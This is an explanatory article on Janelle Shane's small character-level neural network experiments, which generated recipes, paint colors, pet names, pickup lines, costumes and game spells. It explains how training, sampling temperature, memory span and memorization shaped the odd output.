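# Janelle Shane's char-rnn experiments, 2016–2018: paint colors, recipes, cat names and other lists

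## How a small network learns to write one letter at a time

Between 2016 and 2018 Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, trained small neural networks on lists of things such as recipes, paint colors and cat names, and posted the results on her blog. Several of the posts went viral in 2017. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the output resembles a set of examples. Shane used character-level recurrent networks, which took in text one character at a time, kept a running internal state, and predicted the next character. Most of them had no information about English, food or cats except what was in the file she gave them.

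Shane trained the networks as a hobby. *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017), a profile from UC San Diego, where she earned a doctorate in electrical engineering, describes her day job in lasers and Lewisandquark, the Tumblr blog she began in graduate school, which is now called AI Weirdness. She followed the example of Tom Brewe, who had trained a network on a recipe collection and, as Big Think reported, posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub under the question of whether androids dream of cooking. Brewe's recipes were circulating by June 12, 2015, the date of the MetaFilter discussion *YOWL THE COOKIE* (2015). The recipes called for ingredients such as shredded bourbon and chopped water, and according to *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, a Scientific American interview with Shane, they prompted her to try training a network on her own laptop.

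Shane posted her first attempt, AI Weirdness' *The Silicon Gourmet*, on February 29, 2016. She used a 2010 MacBook Pro and char-rnn, an open-source program that Andrej Karpathy, then at Stanford, had released the year before. The program needed one plain text file and a few typed commands. Shane told The Daily Dot in *A scientist is trying to teach a neural network to cook* that her laptop took all day to do what a system with a modern graphics processor could do in half an hour, so she could seldom change a setting and run it again. This is one reason so much of the early evidence comes from single runs.

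### Training

Char-rnn first lists the distinct characters in the training file, including digits, punctuation, the space and the line break, and gives each one a number. *Retro Language Models* (2025), a rebuild of Karpathy's code in newer software, notes that numbering only the characters that occur in the file avoids wasting computation on the rest of the 256 possible bytes. Each character then enters the network as a row of zeros with a single 1 in its own position. This encoding doesn't mark "a" and "A" as related, or vowels as a group, so the network has to learn any such regularity from how the characters are used in the training data.

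The internal state is a list of numbers that serves as a summary of the text so far. De Boom, Demeester and Dhoedt (2018), in *Character-level Recurrent Neural Networks in Practice*, write the update as

hₙ = f(xₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where xₙ is the nth character and hₙ is the state after the network has processed it. In the simplest kind of recurrent network, f multiplies the new character and the old state by two tables of weights, adds the results, and squashes each sum into a fixed range. Char-rnn by default uses a more elaborate kind, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. An LSTM has extra weights that act as gates, controlling how much of each stored number to keep and how much new material to write over it.

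The network uses its state to compute one score for each character in the inventory, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then compares these probabilities with the real text. In *An attempt at implementing char-rnn with PyTorch*, Evans uses a fragment of a fairy tale that breaks off at "ought not to teas", where the correct next letter is "e". The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct letter. If "e" had a probability of 0.67, the error is 0.4; if it had 0.01, the error is 4.6. The program works backward through its calculations to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

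*RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style* includes a training log that shows how much a network can improve this way. The training file held about 46 million characters of English books, with 96 distinct characters. The first error in the log is 4.57, almost exactly what a network would get by giving all 96 characters equal probability (4.56, the natural logarithm of 96), so the network began with no useful information. After some 16,000 adjustments, a little over three passes through the data, the error was 1.01, equivalent to giving the correct character a probability of about 0.36 every time.

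*Character RNN from Andrej Karpathy*, a notebook copy of the training code, lists the default settings. The program processes 50 stretches of 50 characters in parallel, so each adjustment of the weights uses 2,500 predictions. It reserves 5% of the file for testing and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 adjustments. Shane could generate text from any checkpoint, which is how her posts came to show output from partly trained networks.

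### Generation and temperature

To write something new, the program gives the trained network a starting character and gets back the probabilities for the next one. It draws a character at random according to those probabilities, feeds it in as though it were part of the original text, and repeats the process. On AI Weirdness, Shane describes this as repeatedly asking the network "what next?" The line break is also a character, so a name ends when the program happens to draw one. The program can't go back and change a letter, so the network has to continue from any odd one that is drawn. A good deal of the output's charm comes from this, as when an unlucky third letter is followed by the most plausible ending available.

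How often odd letters turn up depends on a setting, the temperature T. If zᵢ is the score of character i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

with the sum running over all the characters. A footnote in *Four Experiments in Handwriting with a Neural Network* gives an equivalent recipe: raise every probability to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they again add up to 1. Suppose that only three characters are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that the same scores recur at each of the ten letters of a name.

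| Temperature | Top choice | Second | Third | Ten top choices in a row | At least one third choice in ten letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 24% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.3% | 80% |

Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the top choice at any one letter by less than a third, but it raises the chance of a name made entirely of top choices about fourteenfold. Char-rnn's default temperature is 1, which is also the top of its intended range, so the last row is included only to show the trend. In real names, the probabilities vary more from letter to letter. The letter after a "q" is nearly certain at any reasonable temperature, while a name can start with many different letters, so the risk of an odd choice is concentrated at a few places.

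Low temperature can also cause problems by making the text repetitive. Evans sampled one network, trained on Hans Christian Andersen, at two settings. At T = 1 it produced varied near-English with invented words such as "crimantable", and at T = 0.1 it kept returning to the beetle, the sun and the sea. Shane usually described the setting as "creativity", and she found that lowering it slightly improved the paint-color results. The term somewhat overstates the effect, because temperature changes only how often less likely characters appear, not what the network has learned from the data.

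### The memory span

In her first recipe post, Shane wrote that the network had "the memory of a goldfish" because it could analyze only 65 characters at a time. She explained that by the time it reached the cooking instructions, the title was no longer among those characters, so it had to guess what the dish was.

The 65 almost certainly refers to char-rnn's sequence length setting, which defaults to 50. During training, the program works backward through the text to calculate how earlier steps contributed to an error. Each character it passes through is like one more layer of a very deep network, and the error signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The code therefore stops after a fixed number of characters, a method called truncated backpropagation through time. Text from further back can still influence the next character, because the code in *Character RNN from Andrej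 Karpathy* uses the final state of one stretch of text as the starting state of the next. In principle, that state can still contain information from 300 characters back.

The setting limits what the network is directly trained to remember. Training never directly rewards it for holding on to the word "soup" for 400 characters, even if doing so would have helped it predict an ingredient. A network may pick up longer habits anyway, and there is evidence that some do. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2016) traced errors back over only 100 characters, but found a unit that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks for about 230. They guessed that such units develop on short quotations and then carry over to long ones. They also compared their best network with a model that predicts from counts of the preceding 20 characters. The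 network had the lower error on *War and Peace*, 1.08 against 1.20, which they took as weak evidence that it was using text from more than 20 characters back.

Keeping track of which casserole a recipe is for takes much more information, though, than keeping track of whether a quotation mark is open, which is a single yes-or-no fact. Shane's account seems right about the effect on her recipes but too strict about the cause.

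Textgenrnn, the text generator by Max Woolf that Shane also used from 2018, by default predicts each character from at most the 40 before it. Shane's settings for a recipe run on AI Weirdness (2018) list a memory of 40 characters. De Boom and colleagues call using a fixed window like this windowed sampling, and distinguish it from progressive sampling, in which the network carries its state forward from one character to the next. They found that carrying the state from one stretch of text to the next during training often made training unstable, depending on the data. Unlike char-rnn, textgenrnn comes with a small network that Woolf had already trained on Reddit posts, so the user's list is not its only source unless the user chooses to start from a blank network.

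In a 2017 post on AI Weirdness, Shane tested memory spans of 50, 20, 10 and 5 characters on the lyrics of 224 Disney songs, about 8,200 lines. At 50, the network reproduced whole lines but kept repeating "Can you paint with all the colors of the wind", which recurs in the song. She reasoned that the line nearly fills the span (it is 45 characters long), so the span can't show how many times the line has already appeared. At 20, the network switched from one song to another where they shared a phrase. At 5, it still produced recognizable words, and one "Birdriillagilisticexpialidocious".

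That last result is less surprising than it looks, because five letters usually determine the sixth in a long, unusual word, and the chain can continue from there. Shane did not name the program she used for the songs. If it was char-rnn, the network's state could have carried a count of the repeated lines, but training had done little to teach the network to keep one.

### Size and memorization

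These networks were small by later standards but large compared with the lists of names they learned from. For the paint colors of May 2017, Shane reported on AI Weirdness that she used two layers of 512 units each and trained for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data) on a list of 7,700 Sherwin-Williams colors. She did not give the number of weights, but one can estimate it by assuming she kept char-rnn's default, the LSTM. A layer with h units and d inputs has 4h(d + h + 2) weights, and the final step from the state to the scores adds h + 1 for each distinct character. For the network in *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, with two layers of 747 units and 96 characters, this gives 7,066,716, exactly the number that char-rnn printed. For two layers of 512 units, it gives between 3.3 and 3.4 million, depending on the number of distinct characters.

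If a line with a color's name and its three color values runs to about 25 characters, the list of 7,700 colors has fewer than 200,000 characters, and the network has about 17 weights for each of them. With a bare list of 2,000 ten-letter names, the same network would have around 150 weights per character. The usual rule of thumb for char-rnn is that the numbers of weights and characters should be about equal, and even a million characters is considered very little. Shane's recipe collection was much larger. It had about 30,000 recipes, and if each ran to a thousand characters (again a guess), the text would have about nine times as many characters as the network has weights.

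With so much spare capacity, a network can lower its error by memorizing entries in the training data, which it then repeats instead of producing new ones. Nothing in the training procedure discourages this, because the error depends only on how well the network predicts the next character. On a short list that the network goes through 50 times, storing the entries works at least as well as learning what paint names have in common. The whole lines of Disney songs are an example of memorization.

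There are partial defenses against memorization. Char-rnn keeps some text out of training. If the error on that text rises while the error on the training data keeps falling, the network has begun to memorize particular entries. For 7,700 colors, however, the default reserve of 5% is only 385 lines, so the test is noisy. Dropout also helps by blanking out a random share of the values passing between layers at each training step, so that no entry can depend on one fixed path through the network. Shane set it to 0.8 for the paint colors, a high setting that removed four out of five values each time. A higher temperature will also break up a memorized entry, mostly by misspelling it.

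None of these guarantees that a particular name is new. A memorized paint name looks just like a well-formed invented one, and the only way to tell them apart is to search the training file for the name.

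## Training runs observed: recipes, cat names, pickup lines and costumes

### Recipes

Shane's 30,000 recipes came to 30 MB of text, or roughly a thousand characters each. On AI Weirdness, she posted samples from four checkpoints, showing the network's output progress from near-random text to something like a cookbook.

The earliest sample came after a few tens of adjustments to the weights. If Shane kept char-rnn's default of processing 50 stretches of text in parallel, the network had by then processed about a hundred recipes' worth of text. It produced lines such as "ooi eb d1ec Nahelrs egv eael". Shane pointed out that this was already better than the random symbols at the start, because most of the letters were lowercase and there were plenty of line breaks. A network can get that far without using the preceding text, by giving "e" a high probability everywhere.

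The network next began to learn words, starting with "teaspoon", one of the most common. Shane's aiweirdness post *What is teaspoons?* shows another early sample, full of "teaspoop", "ceaspoong", "tertlespoon" and "tubrespoon", with only an occasional correct "teaspoon". She suspected that the versions starting with "c" were mixtures of "teaspoon" and "cup". Such blends are expected from a program that generates one letter at a time. Both words often follow a number, so the network splits its probability between "t" and "c", and early in training the first letter does not yet determine the rest of the word.

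A later checkpoint produced recognizable ingredients, such as "4 teaspoon vinegar", but continued the list for pages. This too makes sense as a halfway stage. A recipe may have ten lines of ingredients, but the list ends only once, so the network trains on far more examples of one ingredient following another than of a list ending.

After more training, the network produced "Immediately Cares, Heavy Mim", which had a title, an ingredient list of reasonable length, directions and a yield of six servings. However, the directions began with baking and were interrupted by a line about the recipe's source, and one ingredient was "1 cubed chopped whipped cream". The longest-trained network Shane sampled put the steps in a better order. Its "Pears Or To Garnestmeam" began by browning salmon in oil, called for plastic wrap before refrigeration, and finished with serving. The recipe contained no pears,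 its ingredient list omitted the salmon, and its directions said to chill the dish until the casseroles were tender.

The network reproduced the form of recipes well because it hardly varies and can usually be predicted from the last few words. A food follows a number and a unit, and instructions follow the ingredient list. AI Weirdness' *The neural network doesn’t understand pepper* (2016) shows the network partway through learning one of these patterns. The training recipes contained black pepper, ground pepper, cayenne pepper and green pepper. The network had learned a template of quantity, unit, some word, and "pepper", but not which words could fill the gap, so it produced "rusting pepper", "lame pepper" and "dried caramel pepper".

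The impossible food has at least two causes. The missing salmon is partly a memory problem, because the list of ingredients lay well beyond the 65 characters over which Shane trained the network. Memory can't explain "1 rosemary, peeled" or "½ cup sifted milk", both from AI Weirdness' *The neural network doesn’t understand ingredients*, because each fits easily within that span. Shane's explanation was that the network didn't know what the words meant or whether a substance was a liquid or a powder, and had learned only which kinds of words tend to follow which. This is right but incomplete. The 30,000 recipes must contain a lot of sifted flour and little or no sifted milk, so the network could have learned from the file that "milk" is unlikely after "sifted". It had learned only that "milk" is likely after "cup".

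The same difference between common and rare material can appear within a single recipe. In August 2017, Shane posted several more recipes on AI Weirdness from a network trained on the recipe collection. One of them, "Good Ponesed Dressing", includes the correctly spelled direction "Garnish with coconut and shredded cheese", but a few words later it credits "IObass Cindypissong" and gives a twelve-digit ISBN (real ones have ten or thirteen digits). Many of the original recipes ended with a source, a web address or the name of whoever had typed them in. Shane had written on AI Weirdness in 2016 that these credits were "short and highly varied" and therefore difficult for an algorithm that learns by repetition. The network learned that credits belong near the end of a recipe, but the training data had too few examples of any one name for it to learn the spelling.

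In August 2018 Shane returned to recipes while trying out textgenrnn. She trained it for about 15 hours on an Nvidia K80, a processor rented from Google's cloud service, and sampled it at a temperature of 0.6. It did not produce a usable recipe. One set of directions on AI Weirdness read "Combine sugar and sugar and sprinkle with the sugar", and a dish called "Artich Soup Salad" listed half a teaspoon of salt six times, four in a row.

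The settings largely explain the repeated lines of salt. Textgenrnn's 40-character window holds two such lines and part of a third. After three lines of salt, each further line leaves the program with the same 40 characters, so the probability of another stays the same and the series ends only by chance. The low temperature tends to lengthen it.

### Cats and guinea pigs

Names are short, so a network has little chance to lose track of what came before. In June 2017 the AFK Cat Rescue of Huntsville, Alabama, asked Shane for help naming a group of kittens. The rescue supplied the several hundred names it had used, and a Tumblr reader supplied several thousand more from Toronto's cat register. Shane told the story in the AI Weirdness post *Neural networks + Kittens = !!!*.

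The network's early names, such as "Mumhan", "Aarla" and "Teaw Mos Tilypsronvynkor", didn't make Shane suspicious. When it began producing surnames and titles, as in "Lord Magian", "Belfine Bracken" and "Andend of Karlans", she realized that she had given it the wrong file, a reader's list of characters from Tolkien, George R. R. Martin, Terry Pratchett and other fantasy writers. One output began with "Haldir", the name of an elf in *The Lord of the Rings*. The rescue liked the results anyway and gave the name Parihen the Thawk to a kitten that had survived a ride in a car engine.

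Shane could not spot the mistake early in training, because nothing about the program is specific to cats and its output was still too garbled to show which list she had used. She could recognize the list only after the network had learned patterns larger than a syllable, such as "of" and "the" between two invented names. She described a similar risk in Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), with the example of giving the program cookie recipes when she wanted pickup lines.

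With the right file, the network was repeating six names by the time Shane went to bed: "Hurter, Hurler, Hunty, Hurty, Hunter, Hurker". The names are so similar that the network was probably giving very high probabilities to a few letters in succession. A low temperature would have made this worse, but Shane did not report the setting or investigate the cause. More training stopped the repetition. The rescue named its kittens Jexley Pickle, Mag Jeggles, Snox Boops, Mumcake and Tilly Mapper, and a five-year-old Persian became Big Wiggy Bool.

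Shane sorted the rest of the names by how usable she found them. Her lower groups included badly spelled names, such as "leperaONtiea", and well-formed names, such as "Retchion" and "Clotter", that are unfortunate only to someone who knows English. The network had no basis for treating "Retchion" as a worse name than "Mumcake", because both are easy to pronounce and have common endings, and the training data had no information about which sounds suggest vomiting.

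Shane generated guinea pig names the same month, from a list of only 628 that the Portland Guinea Pig Rescue had compiled. Training took a few minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Neural Network Generates Adorable Names for Rescue Guinea Pigs*. The rescue used "Fuzzable" and "Hanger Dan", among others. Some of the best-known guinea pig names came from other lists. Shane noted in AI Weirdness' *Neural networks can name guinea pigs* (2017) that "Buzzberry" and "Princess Pow" came from her network for 1980s action figures, and that "Fleury White" and "Stargoon" were paint colors. Because these names passed so easily, it seems that readers and rescue staff were responding more to names that sounded cute than to anything the network had learned about guinea pigs.

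In AI Weirdness' *More neural network guinea pig names* (2017), Shane described a second batch, for which she interleaved guinea pig names line by line with the names of superheroes and of metal bands beginning with "Dark", "Death" or "Evil". The network learned to alternate between the kinds of name, as in "Dark Sender, Fuzzy Butt, Deathnip, Hawkeye". To do so, it had to use the previous line when starting the next, which shows that it could learn a pattern longer than a single name as long as the pattern was short and repeated constantly. Sometimes it failed to alternate and produced "Dark Piggy".

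### Pickup lines

Pickup lines are longer than names, and most depend on a joke. Shane gathered her examples from the internet in April 2017 and disliked nearly all of them. In *Can AI learn to flirt?* (2019), an excerpt from her book, she recalls that she considered abandoning the project but went ahead, partly because she had already spent so long collecting the lines.

Early in training the network produced "De'ver dincing you bangting Won pantt ore", one of the samples in Engadget's *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines*. It soon learned the basic formulas, but Shane could count on it to use a word properly only if the word appeared repeatedly in the list, as "heart", "love" and "beautiful" did. She thought she had made the problem worse by including lines about Harry Potter and astrophysics, whose vocabulary appeared nowhere else in the list.

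In her original post, which Smithsonian magazine's *This Artificial Neural Network Generates Absurd Pickup Lines* quotes, Shane wrote that the network learned openings like "You must be a" followed by "because", yet never generated the worst lines, since most of those relied on wordplay. Here is one attempt:

"You must be a tringle? Cause you're the only thing here."

A human version would presumably be a pun on "acute" and "a cute". The two halves of such a pun are only about 20 characters apart, so a short memory is not the main obstacle. Each pun depends on the double meaning of a particular word and may occur only once in the list, while the opening recurs with different words in it. The network therefore had many chances to learn the opening but hardly any to learn what made a given line funny. "Are you a candle? Because you're so hot of the looks with you" comes closest to a working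 joke, but one example can't show whether the network had learned to connect candles with heat or simply drew a word that is common in pickup lines.

The most famous line of the run was "You look like a thing and I love you", which Shane used as the title of her 2019 book. It fits what she said about frequent words, since every word in it is common and the network put "thing" where a human writer would have named a specific object to set up the pun. Shane writes in the book that the network was too simple to pick up the cheesiness or misogyny in its examples and "arrived at a different, arguably better, solution". The line's charm came from this failure to learn, and a network with more capacity or more training might have reproduced the insults as well.

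Shane described the run's results as ranging from incomprehensible to "kind of adorable". In a later post on AI Weirdness, she wrote that her early networks had mostly been unable to produce sentences or even simple phrases.

### Halloween costumes

Shane could not find a large enough list of costumes, so she asked her readers for one and had received more than 4,500 entries by October 2017. The most common were witch (42 entries), ghost (32) and pirate (30). About 300 entries had "sexy" in the name. Shane considered a system that already had information about which words are related, but chose char-rnn because she wanted stranger results.

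Shane reported on AI Weirdness that when she first checked on the training, the output included "Sexy sexy Dombie Sexy Cat" and "Sexy Pot". At her next check, "sexy" was still the only word that made sense, apart from many repetitions of "sexy nurse", which 17 people had submitted. She wrote that she should have expected this, because the network learns the most common words first in such a varied list.

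For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the network's error is about 3 per letter when it has learned only how common the letters are, and almost zero once it has learned the word. Learning to continue "S" with "exy" then reduces the error by about 9 per entry, or 2,700 over one pass through the list. If only one reader submitted "Lake Michigan", learning it reduces the error by about 36. Each adjustment of the weights follows the total error, so "sexy" influences them about 75 times as strongly as "Lake Michigan". For the same reason, the network learned "teaspoon" before the names of cookbook publishers.

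At her third check, Shane found the output "astoundingly good". Business Insider's *A scientist trained AI to come up with Halloween costume ideas* put the time needed at about ten minutes. The network was now combining familiar words into costumes such as "Disco Monster", "Panda Clam" and "Snape Scarecrow". The task suited it unusually well because any two correctly spelled nouns make a costume, and unrelated nouns make a better one. The readers' submissions also helped. They included "Whale-frog" and "sexy Dumbledore", so odd combinations were already a pattern in the data, and some of the network's best costumes may have been close to entries it was trained on.

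Two other habits each came from a single contributor's entries. Names like "Skeleton Ginsburg" and "Zombie Fire Cith Bader Ginsburg" kept appearing because one person had entered about 50 puns on Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, including "Ruth Tater Ginsberg" and "Rock Paper Ginsberg". That made Ginsburg more common than witches in the dataset. The puns change the first words and keep the surname more or less fixed, and the network learned that pattern without the rhyme, so it put almost anything in front of "Ginsburg". "Sports costume" and "General Scare construct" appeared because somebody had pasted in a costume shop's entire inventory, with entries like "Mens Deluxe IT Costume - Size Standard".

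Removing duplicates would have increased the puns' share of the list. Shane reported in AI Weirdness' *Tiny neural net Halloween costumes are the best* (2025) that the collection had grown to over 7,100 entries by 2018, but only 3,173 remained after she removed exact repeats. The contributor's puns, which she now counted at more than 60, were all different, so removing repeats would reduce the witches to a single entry but raise the puns' share from 0.8% to 1.9%. When Shane trained char-rnn on an enlarged collection in 2025, Ginsburg still appeared throughout the output.

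### Short names, long recipes and repeated runs

Shane's cookie experiments show the effect of text length better than a comparison of costumes with recipes, which differ in many other ways. In *How a neural net makes cookies* (AI Weirdness, 2019), she described training a network on the names of about 1,000 existing recipes. It produced "Quitterbread Bars" and "Hand Buttersacks", and people liked these names enough to invent recipes for them. She then trained textgenrnn on 1,000 whole cookie recipes, and the results soon became incoherent.

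Small errors accumulate over a long text. If every word had a 99% chance of making sense after the ones before it, a two-word name would make sense throughout 98% of the time and a 200-word recipe 13% of the time. Errors are also easier to notice in a recipe. Almost any word can be a cat's name, even "Snorp", but anyone who cooks can see what is wrong with "Cut flour into ¼-inch cubes", an instruction in one of Shane's recipes.

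The cookie experiment also showed a weakness in the evidence from all these runs, which is that training involves chance. Textgenrnn wrote a recognizable recipe after three passes through the data, a more chaotic one after six, and a worse one after nine, when it got stuck on the plus signs that some recipes use as decorative borders. Its error on the training data kept falling even as the recipes got worse. Shane mentioned the problem to Max Woolf, who wrote the program, and he urged her to try again. Some later attempts gave directions that nearly made sense. She observed that it helps when researchers report the combined results of several runs.

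Shane described only one run each for the cat names, pickup lines and 2017 costumes, so the "Hurter, Hurler, Hunty" stage could have been an accident that a second run would not repeat. The early appearance of frequent words is a much more reliable finding, because it occurred separately with recipes, pickup lines and costumes and follows from how the program calculates error. Shane did not report the error on text kept out of training for any of these runs. For the guinea pig names, that figure would have meant little, because the reserved text would have held only about 31 names.

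She made no systematic check for copying either. In AI Weirdness' *The neural network has bad ingredient ideas*, she was "pretty sure" that ingredients like "1 tablespoon mold water" were not in her 30,000 recipes. It is harder to assume that a cat's name was new. "Mr Tinkles", which she listed among the network's less successful inventions, is also a Persian cat in the 2001 film *Cats & Dogs*, and a Toronto owner could well have registered a cat by that name. Shane did look up one word when she reran the costumes with a larger version of char-rnn. According to AI Weirdness' *Halloween costumes by tiny neural net* (2025), "mid" did not appear as an adjective in the old data, so "Mid wonka" was a coincidence. She has posted the costume list on GitHub, so anyone can search it for "Panda Clam", but the October 2018 version also includes entries that arrived after the original run.

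## Comparisons: paint colors, game spells and larger models

Shane sometimes changed a setting or a list and ran the program again, and from 2019 she gave similar lists to much larger models. She usually made one run per condition and judged the results by eye, but these informal comparisons give a better idea of which conditions affected the output than single runs do.

### Paint colors

On May 17, 2017, Shane posted the results of training char-rnn on about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams paint names, each paired with the color's red, green and blue (RGB) values from 0 to 255. In *New paint colors invented by neural network*, on AI Weirdness, she explained that she checked progress by sampling at the lowest temperature, which shows what the network has learned most firmly.

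At the first checkpoint the colors were already valid, but the names were strings like "Caae Brae" and "Saae Ble", which Bonnington, in *Researcher trains AI to invent ridiculous new paint color names*, describes as mixtures of brown, blue and gray. It makes sense that the model learned the color values first, because the list has about 23,000 of them, all built from ten digits under the same narrow rules. These rules apply far more often than any spelling rule. For example, a three-digit value always starts with 1 or 2, and if it starts with 2, the next digit is never above 5.

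By the second checkpoint, the network could spell "green" and "gray" but used them for other colors. Even at the end of training, it could match names to only a few basic colors, such as white and red, and not reliably. One "Ice Gray" was mustard yellow, and "Ferry Purple" was brown.

Shane told Meyer (2017), who covered the experiment for The Atlantic, that the network had no concept of color space and processed the values "a digit at a time". People can hardly tell a red value of 199 from one of 200, but the two have no digits in common, while 129 and 229, which are 100 apart, share two. The training error doesn't depend on how close the numbers are either. If the correct value is 200, a network that gives a high probability to 199 gets much the same penalty as one that gives a high probability to 117.

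A hobbyist's experiment from later that year supports this explanation. *Do androids dream of electric blue* (2017) tried to sort about 7,400 paint colors into families such as blue, brown and gray. One method treated every exact value as an unrelated label, so it could not use an example with a value of 184 to learn about 185. It put 23% of the test colors in the right family when the numbers were in LAB, which records a color's lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow. Another method treated the same numbers as quantities, looking up the 16 nearest known colors, and got 74% right. The methods also differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

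Kawakami, Dyer and colleagues (2016), in *Character Sequence Models for Colorful Words*, had already built a character-level network that treated colors as quantities. It read a name letter by letter and output a single point in LAB space. Its error was the squared distance from the true color, so a near miss added little error. They trained it on 670,032 pairs of names and colors from a design website, then asked 111 people whether the real color or the network's better fit a name. For Sherwin-Williams names, people preferred the network's color 69% of the time. The network had 87 times as many training examples as Shane's, so its results can't be attributed to its color coding alone.

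That result also suggests that the company's own names fit their colors loosely. *Do androids dream of electric blue* found one off-white on sale under five names, including "Spanish White", "White Swan" and "Battenberg". When Kawakami and colleagues trained a network to predict names from colors, giving it the color reduced its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely characters it is choosing among) only from 5.9 to 5.5. Over a ten-letter name, that reduction is about the same as narrowing one letter from two equally likely candidates to one. The names in that study came from amateurs, and paint companies may be more literal. Still, learning to spell improves a network's predictions much more than learning to match names to colors, which would explain why Shane's network could spell "gray" before it could recognize a gray.

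### Temperature, color codings and a larger list

Shane posted a follow-up on May 23, this time with long stretches of raw output. She first lowered the temperature slightly. The names matched their colors better, and AI Weirdness reports that the colors began to run in gradients, from greens to browns to blues to yellows, as they must have in the original list. Bonnington saw mostly earthy browns and greens in the sample, with names like "Malora Gray" and "Furgy Brown". Shane concluded that her earlier temperature setting had been making the network's results worse.

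A small change in temperature can matter this much because a color may have nine digits, and an unlikely first digit in one value can turn a gray into a pink. In a gradient, each color also depends on the one before, so an unlikely digit can alter the colors that follow. This is the best controlled of Shane's comparisons, since temperature affects only generation and she could use the same trained network for both lists.

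Readers had suggested that RGB was a poor match for human vision, so Shane also tried LAB and HSV, which codes a color by its hue, saturation and brightness. She kept the network's size, the dropout and the number of epochs the same. As far as she could tell from such a simple experiment, the choice of color coding made little difference. RGB seemed best at reproducing the gradients. She thought this might be because it is more resistant to random disruption.

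A near-tie would be expected if Shane was right about the digits. LAB is useful because similar numbers stand for similar-looking colors, and a network that processes digits as separate symbols gets little benefit from that. But the images were hard to judge. Bonnington thought the HSV results were not much worse than the RGB ones, while Hyperallergic's *From Farty Red to Le Cute White* found that neither HSV nor LAB gave a list of "comprehensible hues".

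The last change, a new dataset, brought the clearest improvement. A reader had compiled a list that also included colors from Behr, Benjamin Moore and a survey by the webcomic xkcd, and had put all the names in lowercase. Nearly every name now plausibly fit its color. The names included "Vermo Turquoise", "Esprisse Blue" and, for a sunny yellow, "Bright Beach". Shane concluded that the answer, as often with neural networks, was "more data".

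She may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the letter case changed along with the size. Char-rnn has to learn "Blue" and "blue" as separate words. When Shane returned to the program in 2025, she wrote on AI Weirdness that "Kpop" and "K-Pop" were as different to it as "That" and "Treat". Putting everything in lowercase therefore gives the network more examples of each word without adding any colors.

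The kind of name changed too. A commenter on Language Log's *The unreasonable hilarity of recurrent neural networks* (2017) explained that people in the xkcd survey typed names for random colors they were shown. These names describe a color, while paint companies choose names to sell it, and this difference alone could have improved the matches. Shane did not give the size of the new list. *Do androids dream of electric blue* counted about 7,100 Behr and Benjamin Moore colors that December, so the list may have only doubled. Shane did not report training on the original 7,700 names in lowercase, which would have separated the effect of letter case from that of the other changes.

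### Game spells

Two experiments with spell names from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons give better evidence about size. For AI Weirdness' *New D&D magic spells, designed by neural network*, Shane trained a network on a list of 365 spells, and it almost immediately reproduced the list word for word and in order. At 15 characters per name, the list would have about 5,500 characters, and a network the size of the one for paint colors would have about 600 weights per character.

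Shane set the temperature very high to break up the copying. Most of the apparent inventions are random errors in a memorized list, and many of the results are only a letter or two away from real spells. "Moss Healing Word" comes from Mass Healing Word, "Stone Share" from Stone Shape, and "Gland Growth", one of her favorites, presumably from Plant Growth.

A reader, Jo Scott, then sent her more than 1,300 spells from the game's fourth edition. Shane published raw output from both networks in AI Weirdness' *A neural network learns to create better D&D spells*. These are the first six lines of each:

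| 365 spells | More than 1,300 spells |
|---|---|
| Wome on frr | Curse Word |
| Eser Wold | Crackling claus |
| Sereisk | Tidal treket |
| Lelent Warder | Swirk with |
| Cleater Secfen | Wall of Storm |
| Spiritul Plage | Acter Lor distertion |

Of the 23 lines from the smaller list, only "Cloud" consists entirely of English words. Nine of the 24 lines from the larger list do, or ten counting "Bund Wind".

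Part of the difference could come from training time. The first network had been through its list 30 times, and Shane did not say how long she trained the second. Even with the same number of passes, the longer list would have produced over three times as many adjustments to the weights. But extra training did not solve the problem with the short list, where Shane had struggled to find any settings that gave results between made-up words and word-for-word copies. With 1,300 spells she found settings that did, although the list was still tiny compared with the network. Some of the well-formed names, such as "Revitalizing Strike", may also be copies, since she did not report checking them against the list.

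The second network also produced many bears ("Summon Storm Bear", "Primal Prayer Bear") and the name "Dave", as in "Charm of the dave" and "Hail to the Dave". Shane thought the network had invented Dave, and she did not explain why either word kept appearing. Searching the training list might have explained it, as it did for the Ginsburg costumes. Her choice of examples may also have contributed. In AI Weirdness' *A neural net names racehorses* (2019), her picks from two networks trained on an unrelated list include "Unbridled Dave" and "Exclusive Bear".

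### Larger models on similar lists

In June 2019 Shane returned to cat names with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had pre-trained on a large amount of internet text. She could fine-tune it by continuing the training on her own list. Language Log's *Cat names from GPT-2* (2019) quotes her as saying she tried it because GPT-2, unlike the earlier network, had mostly learned which letter combinations to avoid.

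The new names were better spelled but not always more suitable. Neatorama's *Cat Names Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives examples from Shane's categories, ranging from the fancy "Pompompur" to "Gangrene", "Dr Fart" and "Serendipitous Kill". GPT-2 produced real words with unpleasant meanings, whereas char-rnn had produced the non-word "Retchion". The Morris Animal Refuge in Philadelphia used the list for its kittens anyway.

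Pre-training did not prevent memorization. For the AI Weirdness post *AIs named by AIs* (2019), Shane fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on 236 spaceship names from Iain M. Banks's novels. This version had 345 million weights, about a hundred times as many as the paint network. She had to stop after six adjustments to the weights, which took only seconds, because the model was already beginning to memorize the list.

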